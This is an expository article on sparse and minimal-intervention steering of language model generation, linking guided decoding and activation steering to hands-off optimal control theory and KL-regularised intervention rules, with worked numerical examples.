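# Sparse and minimal-intervention control of language model generation

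## How a text generator is steered, and what counts as a small intervention

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots and coding assistants run this network repeatedly, adding a little text each time. Developers often want to change the output without retraining the network, for example to make replies less toxic or arithmetic more accurate. They can do this by intervening while the model generates text, which is usually called steering.

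Most steering methods intervene at every step (dense steering). Sparse steering intervenes at a small fraction of the steps, or at a few places inside the network, and leaves the rest to the unmodified model (the base model). Whether that is enough depends on the task and on how one counts interventions, which researchers do in at least four ways.

### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The two often pick the same token because one token is usually much more probable than the rest. In the mathematical reasoning that *Cliff Tokens* (2026) examines, about 95% to 97% of the generated tokens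 were the model's top choice.

The chosen token is then added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. In an example from *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a short reply to someone booking a flight takes eleven passes through the network. The network is the same on every pass, and only its input grows.

In a single pass, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. The lists that come out of a layer are its activations. Each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, drawing on the activations of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the activation of the latest token determines the probabilities for the next one.

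Each token a model generates becomes part of its input, so a small change can affect much of the text that follows. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model how many students miss the cut if 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 get called back. The model immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. They then let a smaller chat model supply a few words wherever the large model was uncertain. The smaller model opened the reply with "Sure, I'd" and later added "So, let's", and the resulting text worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

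### Generation as a controlled system

Control theory studies how to push a system that changes over time towards a desired condition. It distinguishes between the system's state (what one must know to predict its future), how it changes on its own, and the control (the outside push). *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to language models. The state is the list of tokens so far. At each step the control is either a token, which is added to the text, or nothing, in which case the model samples a token as usual.

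Two features set this system apart from a rocket or a chemical plant. The state grows by one token per step, where a rocket's position and speed always take the same few numbers. And in this definition the controller and the model take turns, since each new token comes from one or the other, whereas a thruster adds its force to a motion already under way. Amo Alonso and Pavone use a broader form that also admits partial pushes:

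s(k+1) = φ( s(k), F(s(k)), u(k) )

Here s(k) is the state after k steps, F is the network, φ is the decoding rule and u(k) is the control. Without u(k), the formula describes the base model running alone. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), also counts prompt design and parameter editing as control. An intervention, more narrowly, is a change made during generation to a token, the next-token probabilities or an activation.

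The state of a model under activation steering is the text together with its cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. For a base model running alone, the cache adds no information because the same text always produces the same cache. After an activation edit, the same text can have a different cache. If a developer changes an activation at token 20, the layers above the edit store altered results for that token, and later tokens draw on them even if token 20 itself is unchanged.

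Controllers also differ in whether they measure what they control. A heating timer is open loop because it follows its schedule whatever the room's temperature. A thermostat is closed loop because it measures the temperature and responds to it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses open-loop control, steering each token with a fixed probability regardless of the text. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, closed-loop controller that tracks how far the recent text has fallen short of a target and steers more often while the shortfall lasts. Any rule that decides whether to steer at each token is called the gate.

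### Three places to act

The most direct intervention replaces a token. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small model write mathematical solutions. Wherever its predictions diverged sharply from a stronger model's, they drew that one token from the stronger model's distribution instead.

A gentler option changes the odds and still lets the model draw. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, multiply each candidate's probability by a factor that depends on its value:

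new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp( β · V(text followed by y) )

Value, V, is the expected final score of a text given what the model has written so far. If seven in ten continuations of a half-finished reply would be harmless (score 1) and the other three harmful (score 0), its value is 0.7. The number β sets the strength of the steering. If two candidates have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and lead to values of 0 and 1 respectively, then with β = 1 the second candidate's weight grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, and after rescaling the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. The formula is the solution to the problem of maximising expected reward while limiting the departure from the base model. In practice, Hu and colleagues score only the base model's top few candidates, because scoring the whole vocabulary at each step would take too much computation.

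Guided decoding is the common name for methods that use an outside score, rule or second model to change the next-token choice, so it covers both of these.

Activation steering reaches inside the network instead. In its simplest form, which Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, take as their basic setting, a developer picks a layer and adds a fixed vector to the activation there:

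h becomes h + αv

The vector v gives the direction and α the strength. To find v, researchers commonly run the model on examples with and without the behaviour they want and subtract one average activation from the other. How they collect the activations matters a good deal. In tests on three models, Ye and colleagues got an average success rate of 0.48 when they read activations at the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and about 0.20 when they averaged over answers that displayed it.

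### Four meanings of "small"

The most obvious measure of an intervention's size is the intervention rate, the fraction of generated tokens at which the controller acts. Eshraghi and colleagues, in *Right Token, Right Time*, include it in the steering formula as a switch, h + mαv, where m is 1 at steered tokens and 0 elsewhere. This separates when to act from how strongly. The word "sparse" covers a wide range of rates, and it fits the highest of them only loosely. Shen and colleagues report large gains from replacing about 4% of tokens, Fei and colleagues intervene on about 10%, and Hu and colleagues get most of their best results at rates between 20% and 80%.

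A second measure is the number of places an intervention changes inside the network. The coin-flip experiments of Eshraghi and colleagues alter a single layer. *GAPS* (2026) works on individual coordinates of an activation and changes a coordinate only when its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. This measure is independent of the number of moments at which a method intervenes, since a method can edit a few coordinates at every token of a reply, or every layer at just one token.

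Magnitude, the third measure, is the length of the added vector. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, train a linear probe w at each layer to detect toxicity. If the activation falls in the region the probe marks as toxic, they add the shortest vector that moves it to the boundary; otherwise they add nothing. The vector's length is the amount by which the probe's reading exceeds a ceiling, divided by the length of w. For example, if the reading is 5, the ceiling is 3 and w has length 2, the added vector has length 1. Amo Alonso and Pavone call the range where the correction is zero a dead zone. The method keeps the added vectors short, but it checks every layer at every token and may act at many of them. It also finds the shortest vector for each layer separately, and as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, these need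 not add up to the smallest total.

The fourth measure ignores the mechanism and looks at the effect on the model's predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p over next tokens y, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is zero only when q and p are identical. The reweighting example above, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.64, gives a divergence of 0.12 nats. Forcing a token gives a divergence of minus the logarithm of its base probability, which is 0.1 nats for a token with a base probability of 90% and 6.9 for one with a probability of one in a thousand. The total for a whole text is the sum of the expected per-token divergences. Untouched tokens add nothing to this sum under guided decoding, but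 they may add something under activation steering because of the altered cache.

The order of q and p matters, and figures calculated with different orders can't be compared. Hu and colleagues put the steered distribution first, as above. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) puts the base distribution first, so the value for a forced token is infinite whenever the base model gave any other token a nonzero probability.

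Steering vectors of the same length can produce very different KL divergences because the layers above the edit process the push differently in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. The divergence varies even when the push has a constant effect on the odds. Suppose a push makes a polite word 7.4 times likelier relative to a rude one. If the base model was evenly split between them, the polite word goes from 50% to 88%, a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. If the base model gave the polite word a 0.1% chance, the same push raises it only to 0.7%, a divergence of about 0.008 nats, and the model almost certainly still produces the rude word. *Neural Procedural Memory* handles this by setting a ceiling on the KL divergence and using the largest strength from a list of candidates that stays under it.

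### The cost of deciding

None of the four measures includes the computation needed to decide whether to intervene, which can be far greater than that of the intervention itself. Shen and colleagues use a gate that replaces few tokens but compares the predictions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with those of an 8-billion-parameter model at every step, so the large model runs throughout. They describe the gate as a diagnostic tool rather than an efficient system, and report that a gate based on the small model's own uncertainty needs less computation and keeps most of the benefit. Hu and colleagues call their value model only at gated tokens, but in their standard setting it is as large as the language model and must stay in memory throughout.

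Other gates add almost no computation. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues calculate theirs from an activation the model has already computed, which takes roughly a millionth of the computation of a pass through the network. *Nudging* falls in between, adding about 15% to running time once the software caches earlier work. In a test without caching, two dense alternatives that combine several models' probabilities at every token took about 11 and 19 times as long as *Nudging* on the same hundred maths problems.

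The measures can be compared using an invented example in which two controllers each steer a 100-token reply. Controller A runs a second model at every step and replaces two tokens in total, each with a token that had a one in a thousand probability under the base model. Controller B adds a weak vector at one layer at every token, and each addition shifts the next-token distribution by 0.01 nats.

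| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at which it acts | 2 | 100 |
| Layers it edits | 0 | 1 |
| Length of each push | does not apply | short |
| Total KL divergence | 13.8 nats | 1 nat |
| Extra passes through a second model | 100 | 0 |

A's intervention rate is one-fiftieth of B's, but its KL divergence is about fourteen times larger. Much of that divergence comes from the choice of replacement words. If the base model had given each replacement a probability of 0.3, A's total would have been 2.4 nats. Vector length can't be used to compare A and B, because a replaced token has no vector length. Only the intervention rate and the KL divergence apply to all three places to intervene.

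### At equal effect

A controller that does nothing is the smallest by every measure, so counting interventions is useful only alongside a measure of their effect. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues compared gates on general instructions while steering against toxicity. One gate steered only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. An AI judge preferred its replies to unsteered ones 58.6% of the time, the highest score that judge gave any gate. But at such low rates, this gate was also among those that changed behaviour least, and Eshraghi and colleagues attribute its high score to how lightly it steered.

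A fair comparison fixes the effect first, such as the same drop in toxicity or the same accuracy, and then measures the total intervention each controller needed to achieve it. The central question about sparse control is when a few corrections require less total intervention than many for the same effect. The answer may depend on how intervention is measured. In the coin-flip experiments of Eshraghi and colleagues, the best-performing strength rose as the intervention rate fell, so larger corrections partly offset the reduction in their number.

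## What control theory proves about acting rarely

For some physical systems, engineers can prove when a few strong corrections do as well as constant steering. They compare all the controls that bring the system to a given state at a given time. The control that acts for the shortest time often uses more energy than one that acts the whole time.

### Arriving on time with the control mostly off

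Train drivers save energy by coasting between stations, and some cars switch off the engine at a standstill. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014), in *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, turned this habit into a general problem: reach the target on time while keeping the control at exactly zero for as long as possible. They describe the system by how its state x changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

The function f gives the system's motion without intervention, u is the control, and g determines how the control affects the system in each state. The system starts from a given state and must be at the target at time T. The control can push in either direction with a force of at most 1. T must be longer than the shortest time in which this force could bring the system to the target.

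Three costs measure the control:

L0 = the total time during which u is not zero

L1 = ∫ |u| dt

L2 = ∫ u² dt

L0 divided by T is the continuous-time version of the intervention rate. Engineers call L2 the energy and L1 the fuel, since a thruster burns propellant in proportion to its force. A push at full force for 2 seconds scores 2 on all three measures. Half the force for 4 seconds delivers the same total push, so L1 is still 2, but L0 rises to 4 and L2 falls to 1.

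L0 is hard to minimise directly because a push at one millionth of full strength counts as much as a full push. Weakening a push doesn't reduce L0 until the push reaches zero, so L0 gives no guidance to methods that improve a control gradually. L1 falls smoothly as the push weakens, and standard software can easily minimise it for linear systems. Nagahara and colleagues proved that, under a condition called normality, exactly the same controls minimise both L0 and L1, so an engineer can minimise L0 by minimising L1.

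### Why the control is full on, off or full reverse

Let s(t) be how much a unit of push at time t helps the system reach its target, relative to the price of that push under L1. By Pontryagin's minimum principle, a standard result in optimal control, the L1-optimal control at each moment minimises

|u| − s(t)·u

On either side of zero this expression is a straight line in u, so its lowest point lies at zero or at one of the limits. If s(t) is above 1, the expression keeps falling as u increases from zero to its upper limit, so the best control is full on. If s(t) is below −1, the best control is full reverse. In between, any push would raise the expression, so the control stays off. Engineers call this pattern bang-off-bang. Since s(t) changes continuously, it must pass through the range where the control is off to get from above 1 to below −1, so there is always a pause between a push and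 a reversal.

A partial push can be optimal only while s(t) is exactly 1 or −1, where benefit and price balance at every strength. A problem is normal if this happens only at isolated instants. The proof of the equivalence is then short. Because the force never exceeds 1, the L1 cost of any control is at most its L0 cost. For a control that is always full on, off or full reverse, the two costs are equal. So if u₁ minimises L1, and u is any control that reaches the target on time,

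L0(u₁) = L1(u₁) ≤ L1(u) ≤ L0(u)

and no control acts for less time than u₁. If u is itself one of the sparsest controls, the two ends of the chain are equal, so u minimises L1 as well.

How rarely a controller needs to act depends on how hard it is allowed to push. Without a limit on force, an engineer could always double the force and halve its duration, so there would be no shortest push.

L0 also measures the total time the control is active, not the number of separate pushes, so ten one-second bursts count the same as one ten-second burst. For well-behaved linear systems, Nagahara and colleagues show that the control switches on or off at most 2nm(1 + Tω/π) times, where n is the number of state variables, m the number of inputs and ω the frequency of the system's fastest natural oscillation. This bound grows with ω, so a system that oscillates quickly may need many short bursts.

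### Moving a cart by one unit

A frictionless cart of mass 1 must move one unit in 5 seconds, starting and ending at rest, with a force of at most 1. Engineers call this system a double integrator, because force changes the speed and speed changes the position. The sparsest control pushes at full force for a time τ, coasts, and then brakes at full force for a time τ. The cart covers τ²/2 while speeding up, τ(5 − 2τ) while coasting and τ²/2 while braking, which adds up to τ(5 − τ). Setting this equal to 1 gives τ ≈ 0.209, so the control is on for 0.42 seconds, about 8% of the time.

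The control that uses the least energy applies force at every moment except the midpoint. The force falls linearly from 0.24 at the start to −0.24 at the end.

| | Sparsest control | Minimum-energy control |
|---|---|---|
| Time on (L0) | 0.42 | 5 |
| Fuel (L1) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Energy (L2) | 0.42 | 0.096 |
| Greatest force | 1 | 0.24 |

The sparsest control acts for a twelfth of the time and uses 30% less fuel, but it uses more than four times the energy. Under L2, doubling the force quadruples the energy used per second, so spreading the effort over more time uses less energy. If the cart's motor could push with a force of 2, the sparsest control would act for only 0.20 seconds, and its energy would rise to 0.82.

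The timing of the two pushes follows from s(t). A push at time t changes the cart's speed for the rest of the trip, so it shifts the final position in proportion to the time left. Pushing early therefore gains the most distance, and braking late loses the least. For this trip, s(t) falls in a straight line from 1.09 to −1.09 and is outside the range from −1 to 1 only during the first and last 0.21 seconds.

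Coasting works because the cart keeps its speed after the push stops. With a deadline of 2 seconds, the shortest possible, the control would have to be on the whole time. With a deadline of 10 seconds, it would be on for 0.20 seconds, or 2% of the time. If friction quickly stopped the cart, the control would have to act much more of the time. For a language model, the equivalent question is whether a correction lasts after the intervention stops.

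The time the force must be on also grows with the error. Moving the cart two units in 5 seconds takes 0.88 seconds of full force, slightly more than twice as much as moving it one unit. Ikeda and Nagahara (2015), in *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption*, proved that for linear systems with one input, the minimum time the control must be on is a convex function of the starting state, so doubling a deviation at least doubles the control time needed to correct it by the same deadline.

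Abrupt full-force pushes don't suit every machine, so Nagahara and colleagues also study an objective that adds an L2 term to the L1 term. The resulting control stays off while s(t) is small, then pushes in proportion to how far s(t) exceeds the threshold, up to the limit. It is somewhat less sparse, but its pushes are gentler.

### When the fuel cost doesn't single out the sparse control

The equivalence can fail in very simple systems. Chatterjee, Nagahara and colleagues (2016), in *Characterization of Maximum Hands-Off Control*, consider a single integrator, in which the control changes the position directly. The position must go from 3 to 0 in 5 seconds, again with a force of at most 1. Either full force for 3 seconds or a constant force of 0.6 for all 5 seconds will do this. Both use 3 units of fuel, as does every other control that reaches 0 on time without pushing the wrong way. Minimising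 L1 therefore doesn't favour the short push, even though its L0 is 3 and the long push's is 5. The long push is better if the aim is to minimise energy, since it uses 1.8 units against 3 for the short push.

In this system a push has the same effect whenever it comes, so s(t) is constant. It equals the threshold for the full 5 seconds, so normality fails over the whole interval. The sparsest control isn't unique, because any 3 seconds of full force will work, whether continuous or split up, early or late. When a push is equally effective at every moment, there are no critical moments for the theory to identify.

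The cart can have the same problem if it starts out moving. Ikeda and Nagahara place it one unit from the target, rolling towards it at speed 1, with 5 seconds to stop there. The sparsest control coasts for half a second, brakes at full force for one second and then stays off. Braking at half force for the first two seconds also stops the cart at the target and uses the same fuel, but the control is on for twice as long. When Ikeda and Nagahara minimised L1 numerically, the software returned a spread-out control instead of a sparse one. The earlier trip from rest to rest avoids this because the cart needs both a push and a brake, while the rolling cart needs only a brake. On the earlier trip, s(t) therefore has to fall from above 1 to below −1, so it can't stay at either threshold.

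Much of the theory holds without normality. For linear systems with one input, Ikeda and Nagahara proved that a sparsest control exists whenever the target is reachable, and that any such control is always full on, off or full reverse and also minimises the L1 norm, or fuel use. A control that minimises fuel may be spread over more time than a sparsest one, but the minimum L1 and L0 norms are always equal, so minimising fuel still gives the least possible time on.

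To recover the sparse control itself, they replace |u| in the objective with |u| raised to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, a push at a quarter of full force incurs half the penalty of a full push but has only a quarter of the effect. Partial pushes are therefore penalised more for the same effect, and only the sparsest controls minimise the objective. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader family of penalties with the same property. None of these penalties is convex, so they lack the property that made L1 easy to minimise.

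Language models generate text in steps rather than continuously. Nagahara and colleagues state a version of their theorem for systems that move in steps, but normality is much rarer there. With one input and N steps, there are only 3^N sequences of full pushes, pauses and full reversals. In a linear system that can run backwards, each sequence reaches the target from exactly one starting state. From any other start, at least one step needs a partial push, and normality fails. However, L1 minimisation is then a linear program, which has a solution with at most n partial pushes for n state variables. That solution acts on fewer than n more steps than the sparsest control. For the cart, this means at most one extra step, but the guarantee is weak for a system with thousands of state variables, such as the activations of a language model.

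### Disturbances and uncertain systems

Nagahara and colleagues also give a closed-loop version of these open-loop controls for linear systems with one input and bounded disturbances. The controller measures the state and computes the shortest time in which it could reach the target. It divides that time by r, the maximum fraction of the time it may act, to set its next deadline. It then applies the sparsest control for that deadline and measures again when the deadline arrives. Reaching the target in the shortest time and then applying no control until the deadline would use exactly the fraction r, so the sparsest control never uses more. The controller doesn't use the state between measurements, whereas event-triggered control monitors it and acts when the error crosses a limit.

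A smaller r means longer deadlines, during which disturbances can build up. In one example, a one-dimensional system that returns to the target by itself, the disturbance can be as strong as the control. With r = 0.6, the theory guarantees an error of at most 0.69 at each measurement after the start, compared with 0.5 as r approaches 1. In simulation, the controller acted only 15% of the time. In another example, the system moves away from the target without control, and acting about 11% of the time kept it close.

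Engineers may also be unsure of the system itself. In *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control*, Ganguly and Kashima (2026) look for a single control that works for every value of some uncertain parameters. Each value gives a different system, and no one control can bring them all to exactly the same point, so each only has to end inside a target region. Ganguly and Kashima prove that L0 and L1 again have the same optimal controls if the problem is normal and the control's effects on the different systems do not cancel out when averaged over the worst cases.

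The test system is a mass with a spring and damper, three of whose parameters may each be off by up to 0.1. The sparse control brought the system into the target region in all 10,000 random variants tested. Designing the control for only a random sample of variants gave a slightly lower cost but was less reliable, and several trajectories missed the region. From another starting state, the fully robust control had a cost of 89.0, while controls designed for 200 and 1,000 sampled variants had costs of 82.9 and 87.0. The robust control remains open loop, and each variant keeps the same parameters throughout. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a system with new randomness at every step, such as a language model that samples its output.

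### Few inputs at once, and few places to act

In a linear system that moves in steps, sparsity can also mean that only s of the many inputs may act at any one step. Ballotta and colleagues report that this restriction rarely makes a state unreachable. If the unrestricted inputs can take the system from any state to any other, one input at a time is enough, provided the system doesn't erase information by itself. If each step erases d independent directions of the state, the final step's inputs have to fill in those directions, so s must be at least d.

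Limiting how many inputs can act at once mainly makes control slower. With 100 state variables and one input at a time, reaching an arbitrary state can take 100 steps. With ten inputs at a time, the number of steps is between 10 and 91, depending on the system. Just stabilizing an unstable system requires no more inputs at once than it would without the limit.

Choosing a small, fixed set of sites is harder. A linear system's motion splits into independent patterns, or modes, and each mode responds to pushes only at certain sites. If the modes are distinct, the chosen sites give full control as long as each mode responds to at least one of them. For example, if four modes respond at sites {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {2, 4}, sites 2 and 3 are enough, but no single site is.

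Finding the smallest such set is a classic hard problem in computer science. Ballotta and colleagues describe a 2014 proof by Olshevsky that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a set within a factor of c log n of the smallest size, for some constant c. A simple greedy method, which keeps adding the site that brings the most new modes under control, is guaranteed to get about as close as that limit allows. It did far better on random networks of up to 100 nodes, where it never needed more than two sites and needed only one in over 99% of cases.

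Finding the fewest sites for reaching a single target state is, in the worst case, much harder than finding the fewest for full control, even though it asks for less. Ballotta and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Jadbabaie and colleagues that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee coming within a certain factor of the smallest number of sites, where that factor grows faster than any power of log n. The contributions of the chosen sites have to add up to one particular change in the state. A site that achieves nothing alone may be essential in combination with another, so a greedy search can overlook it. Steering a language model towards one behaviour is more like this problem than like full control, though a worst-case result doesn't show that typical cases are hard.

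Controlling a system from few sites can also take a lot of energy. Ballotta and colleagues describe a study of brain networks, modelled as 90 connected regions, in which controlling any single region was enough in principle to control the whole network. The energy needed varied by orders of magnitude depending on the region. When the researchers chose sites so that every region was at most one connection away from a controlled one, they needed only about 10% of the regions, and the energy was comparable to driving all 90. Picking the best-connected regions was an inefficient way to achieve this coverage, because those regions are mostly connected to each other.

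### Correcting only what harms the task

Hands-off control determines when to act but assumes that the target is right. Research on human movement suggests how to define the target. People who repeat a movement reach the goal reliably, although the details differ every time. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal Feedback Control as a Theory of Motor Coordination*, explained this by a minimal intervention principle, under which an optimal controller corrects deviations only if they interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation is worse than leaving it alone, because each correction takes effort and a stronger muscle command adds more random error.

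A small example shows how this works. Suppose two fingers press with forces x₁ and x₂, and the task is to make the total equal 10. The controller can adjust the forces by u₁ and u₂, and it minimises

(x₁ + u₁ + x₂ + u₂ − 10)² + c(u₁² + u₂²)

where c combines the cost of effort and the extra noise. With e for the current error in the total, x₁ + x₂ − 10, the best adjustment is

u₁ = u₂ = −e / (2 + c)

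The controller's correction depends only on the total force. If the fingers press with 8 and 2, the controller does nothing, because the total is already 10. If they press with 7 and 5, the total is too high by 2, and with c = 0.5 the controller reduces each force by 0.8. This leaves an error of 0.4, because the effort of removing the rest would outweigh the benefit. A controller that aimed for 5 and 5 would make corrections in both cases and add noise each time.

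This principle is sparse in a different sense from hands-off control. A controller that follows it ignores some kinds of deviation entirely, but it keeps making small corrections while the total is even slightly off, because its cost is quadratic. A controller could combine the two approaches by using the task to define the error and a threshold to decide when to correct it.

The distinction matters for text because many different wordings can serve the same purpose. Shen and colleagues' gate reacts to any large disagreement between its two models, which may include a harmless choice between two phrasings. A controller that followed the minimal intervention principle would act only on differences that reduce value.

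### What a language model breaks

The theorems assume that the engineer can predict how the system will respond to an intervention. Even with all of a language model's weights, a developer could compute s(t), the benefit of acting now, only by following the effect of one change through every likely continuation of the text. The closest substitute is an imperfect estimate of how much an intervention would raise the value. Nagahara and colleagues acknowledge that checking normality generally requires solving the optimal control problem first, even for a nonlinear system with known equations.

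Hands-off control also assumes that, in any given state, the effect of a push is proportional to its strength. The equivalence proof depends on this assumption, which makes full force the best choice whenever any force is worthwhile. Replacing a token doesn't fit the assumption because a replacement has no half-strength or opposite version. Adding a vector to an activation fits better at the layer where it is added, but later layers can amplify or dampen the change, so doubling the vector doesn't necessarily double the effect.

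Reachability is uncertain too. The target for a text is better described as a region of acceptable endings, like the one Ganguly and Kashima use, than as a single state. Nobody can calculate the shortest time a model needs to reach that region under a given limit on steering. If a reply is already committed to a wrong answer and has five tokens left, the permitted steering may not be enough to correct it. The length of the reply often isn't fixed in advance either, so the controller lacks the deadline that the sparse solution uses to time its interventions.

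The limit on force is perhaps the most awkward assumption. The theorems allow any force up to 1 and none above it, but a language model has no such sharp boundary. Stronger activation edits tend to do increasing damage to the rest of the text, so a penalty that rises steeply with strength, like L2, is more realistic. But under L2 the cart did best with a weak push throughout, so we can't assume that hands-off control is also optimal for text. A sparse controller for text needs a penalty suited to random choices between tokens. The usual candidate is KL-regularised control, which penalises each departure from the base model's probabilities.

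## When a few corrections are optimal for a language model

Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, trace KL-regularised control to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2006, and explain that its penalty on departures from default behaviour makes the best policy unusually easy to compute. Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, give the example of a tracker that moves at random over a network unless following a target is worthwhile.

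### The best trade-off between value and KL divergence

Let p be the base model's distribution at one step, q the steered distribution and V(y) the value of the text if it continues with token y. The controller chooses q to maximise

E_q[V] − λ · KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over tokens drawn from q. The number λ is the price of one nat of divergence, in the same units as the score. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses an objective of the same form and points out its two extremes. With λ near zero only the reward matters, and with a very large λ only the cost does.

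The solution is the reweighting formula that Hu and colleagues use, with β equal to 1/λ:

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(V(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(V/λ)]

Solving this for V(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any q,

E_q[V] − λ · KL(q‖p) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(q‖q*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches when q equals q*. So q* is the best distribution, and its value is λ ln Z.

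A token with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, because choosing it would make the divergence infinite, as Guan and colleagues note. Language models give every token some probability, so no token is strictly forbidden. But forcing a token with a base probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the divergence, which at λ = 0.5 is worth doing only if it raises the value by more than 6.9.

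### Why the penalty alone leads to dense steering

The formula leaves the base distribution unchanged only if all possible next tokens have the same value. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and lead to values of 0.51 and 0.50. With λ = 0.5, the optimal controller shifts the odds from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. It makes this change even though the objective improves by only 0.000025, because nothing in the objective discourages small changes.

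Multiplying the base probabilities by exp(εV) for a small ε, then rescaling, raises the expected value by about ε · Var(V), where Var(V) is the variance of V under the base model. The KL divergence is only about ε² · Var(V)/2. Halving ε halves the gain in expected value but quarters the KL divergence, so the gain always exceeds the KL penalty when ε is small enough. KL divergence behaves in this way like the L2 energy penalty, under which the cart's motor ran almost continuously.

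*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to design a penalty for steering vectors. The method adds a vector to the activation just before the network computes its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For small vectors, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the resulting changes in the logits. The method optimises a separate vector for every position in the response, so "minimally invasive" refers to the size of the departure rather than the number of positions changed. In tests on four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, it achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

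A controller can be sparse without an added penalty on interventions if it only has to meet a minimum standard. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem in which the controller minimizes KL divergence from the base model while keeping the expected value at each step at or above a floor. If the base model already meets the floor, the optimal controller does nothing. Otherwise it tilts the probabilities just enough to meet it. For example, if the floor is 0.8 and the base model gives 70% probability to an option with value 1 and 30% to an option with value 0, the controller changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. The drawback is that the controller ignores any improvement above the floor, so it would not shift probability from an option with value 0.8 to one with value 1.

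### Adding a price for each intervention

An investor who pays a fee on every trade shouldn't adjust a portfolio every minute. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) builds on impulse control, a branch of control theory that deals with such problems. The controller leaves the system alone most of the time and acts in separate bursts. In one formulation, the penalty for each action is a fixed amount plus an amount that depends on the action's size.

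For a text generator, the charge for each intervention can be a fixed price c plus λ times the KL divergence. The rule this produces is an original derivation from standard ingredients, not a published theorem. If the controller does nothing at a step, the expected value is E_p[V]. If it acts, it can do no better than q*, which is worth λ ln Z, and it must also pay c. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if

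G = λ ln E_p[exp(V/λ)] − E_p[V] > c

The gain G is zero when all possible tokens have the same value and positive otherwise. The fixed penalty c is the same for every correction, so when the controller acts, the best correction is the same q* that a dense controller would use with the same values. The penalty c affects when the controller acts, and the KL penalty sets the strength of the correction.

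When the differences in value are small compared with λ, the gain is approximately

G ≈ Var(V) / (2λ)

This follows from the earlier approximation with ε = 1/λ. The variance gives more weight to likely tokens, so a terrible continuation that the base model would almost never choose adds little to it.

When λ is close to zero, G is close to the gap between the best token's value and the average value. G approaches zero as λ grows, and the controller never acts when λ is very large. *MInTRL* (2026) uses the first term of G as a training target and describes the same limits, with the term moving from the maximum reward to the mean as λ grows.

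### Three positions in a text

Three invented positions show how this rule differs from one based on uncertainty. At the first, the model chooses between two synonyms. At the second, it chooses between a sound approach and one that fails. At the third, it continues well except for a 1% chance of writing something disastrous, which has a value of −9. The penalty is λ = 0.5 per unit of divergence and c = 0.05 per intervention.

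| | Synonyms | Fork | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probabilities | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 99% / 1% |
| Values | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −9 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.056 |
| Best steered probabilities | 50% / 50% | 94.5% / 5.5% | nearly 100% / nearly 0% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.191 | 0.010 |
| Gain G | 0 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| Optimal rule (G above 0.05) | leave alone | act | act |
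| Entropy rule (entropy above 0.6) | act | act | leave alone |

At the fork, the average of exp(V/λ) is 0.7e² + 0.3, or 5.47. Half its logarithm is 0.85, and subtracting the unsteered value of 0.70 leaves a gain of 0.15. At the third position, steering raises the expected value from 0.90 to 1.00. Removing a token with 1% probability takes only 0.01 nats, so the gain is nearly the full 0.10.

Many gates use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, because it takes little compute. Entropy depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not their values, so a gate with a threshold of 0.6 can intervene on a harmless choice between synonyms and miss a disastrous token. Such a gate can still work if the model tends to be uncertain at the tokens that matter, but this has to be measured.

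The variance approximation is poor when the stakes are this high. It gives a gain of 0.21 at the fork and 0.99 at the third position, where the true gain is only about a tenth as large. Steering can't recover more than the 0.1 of expected value lost to the disaster, however bad the disaster is relative to λ.

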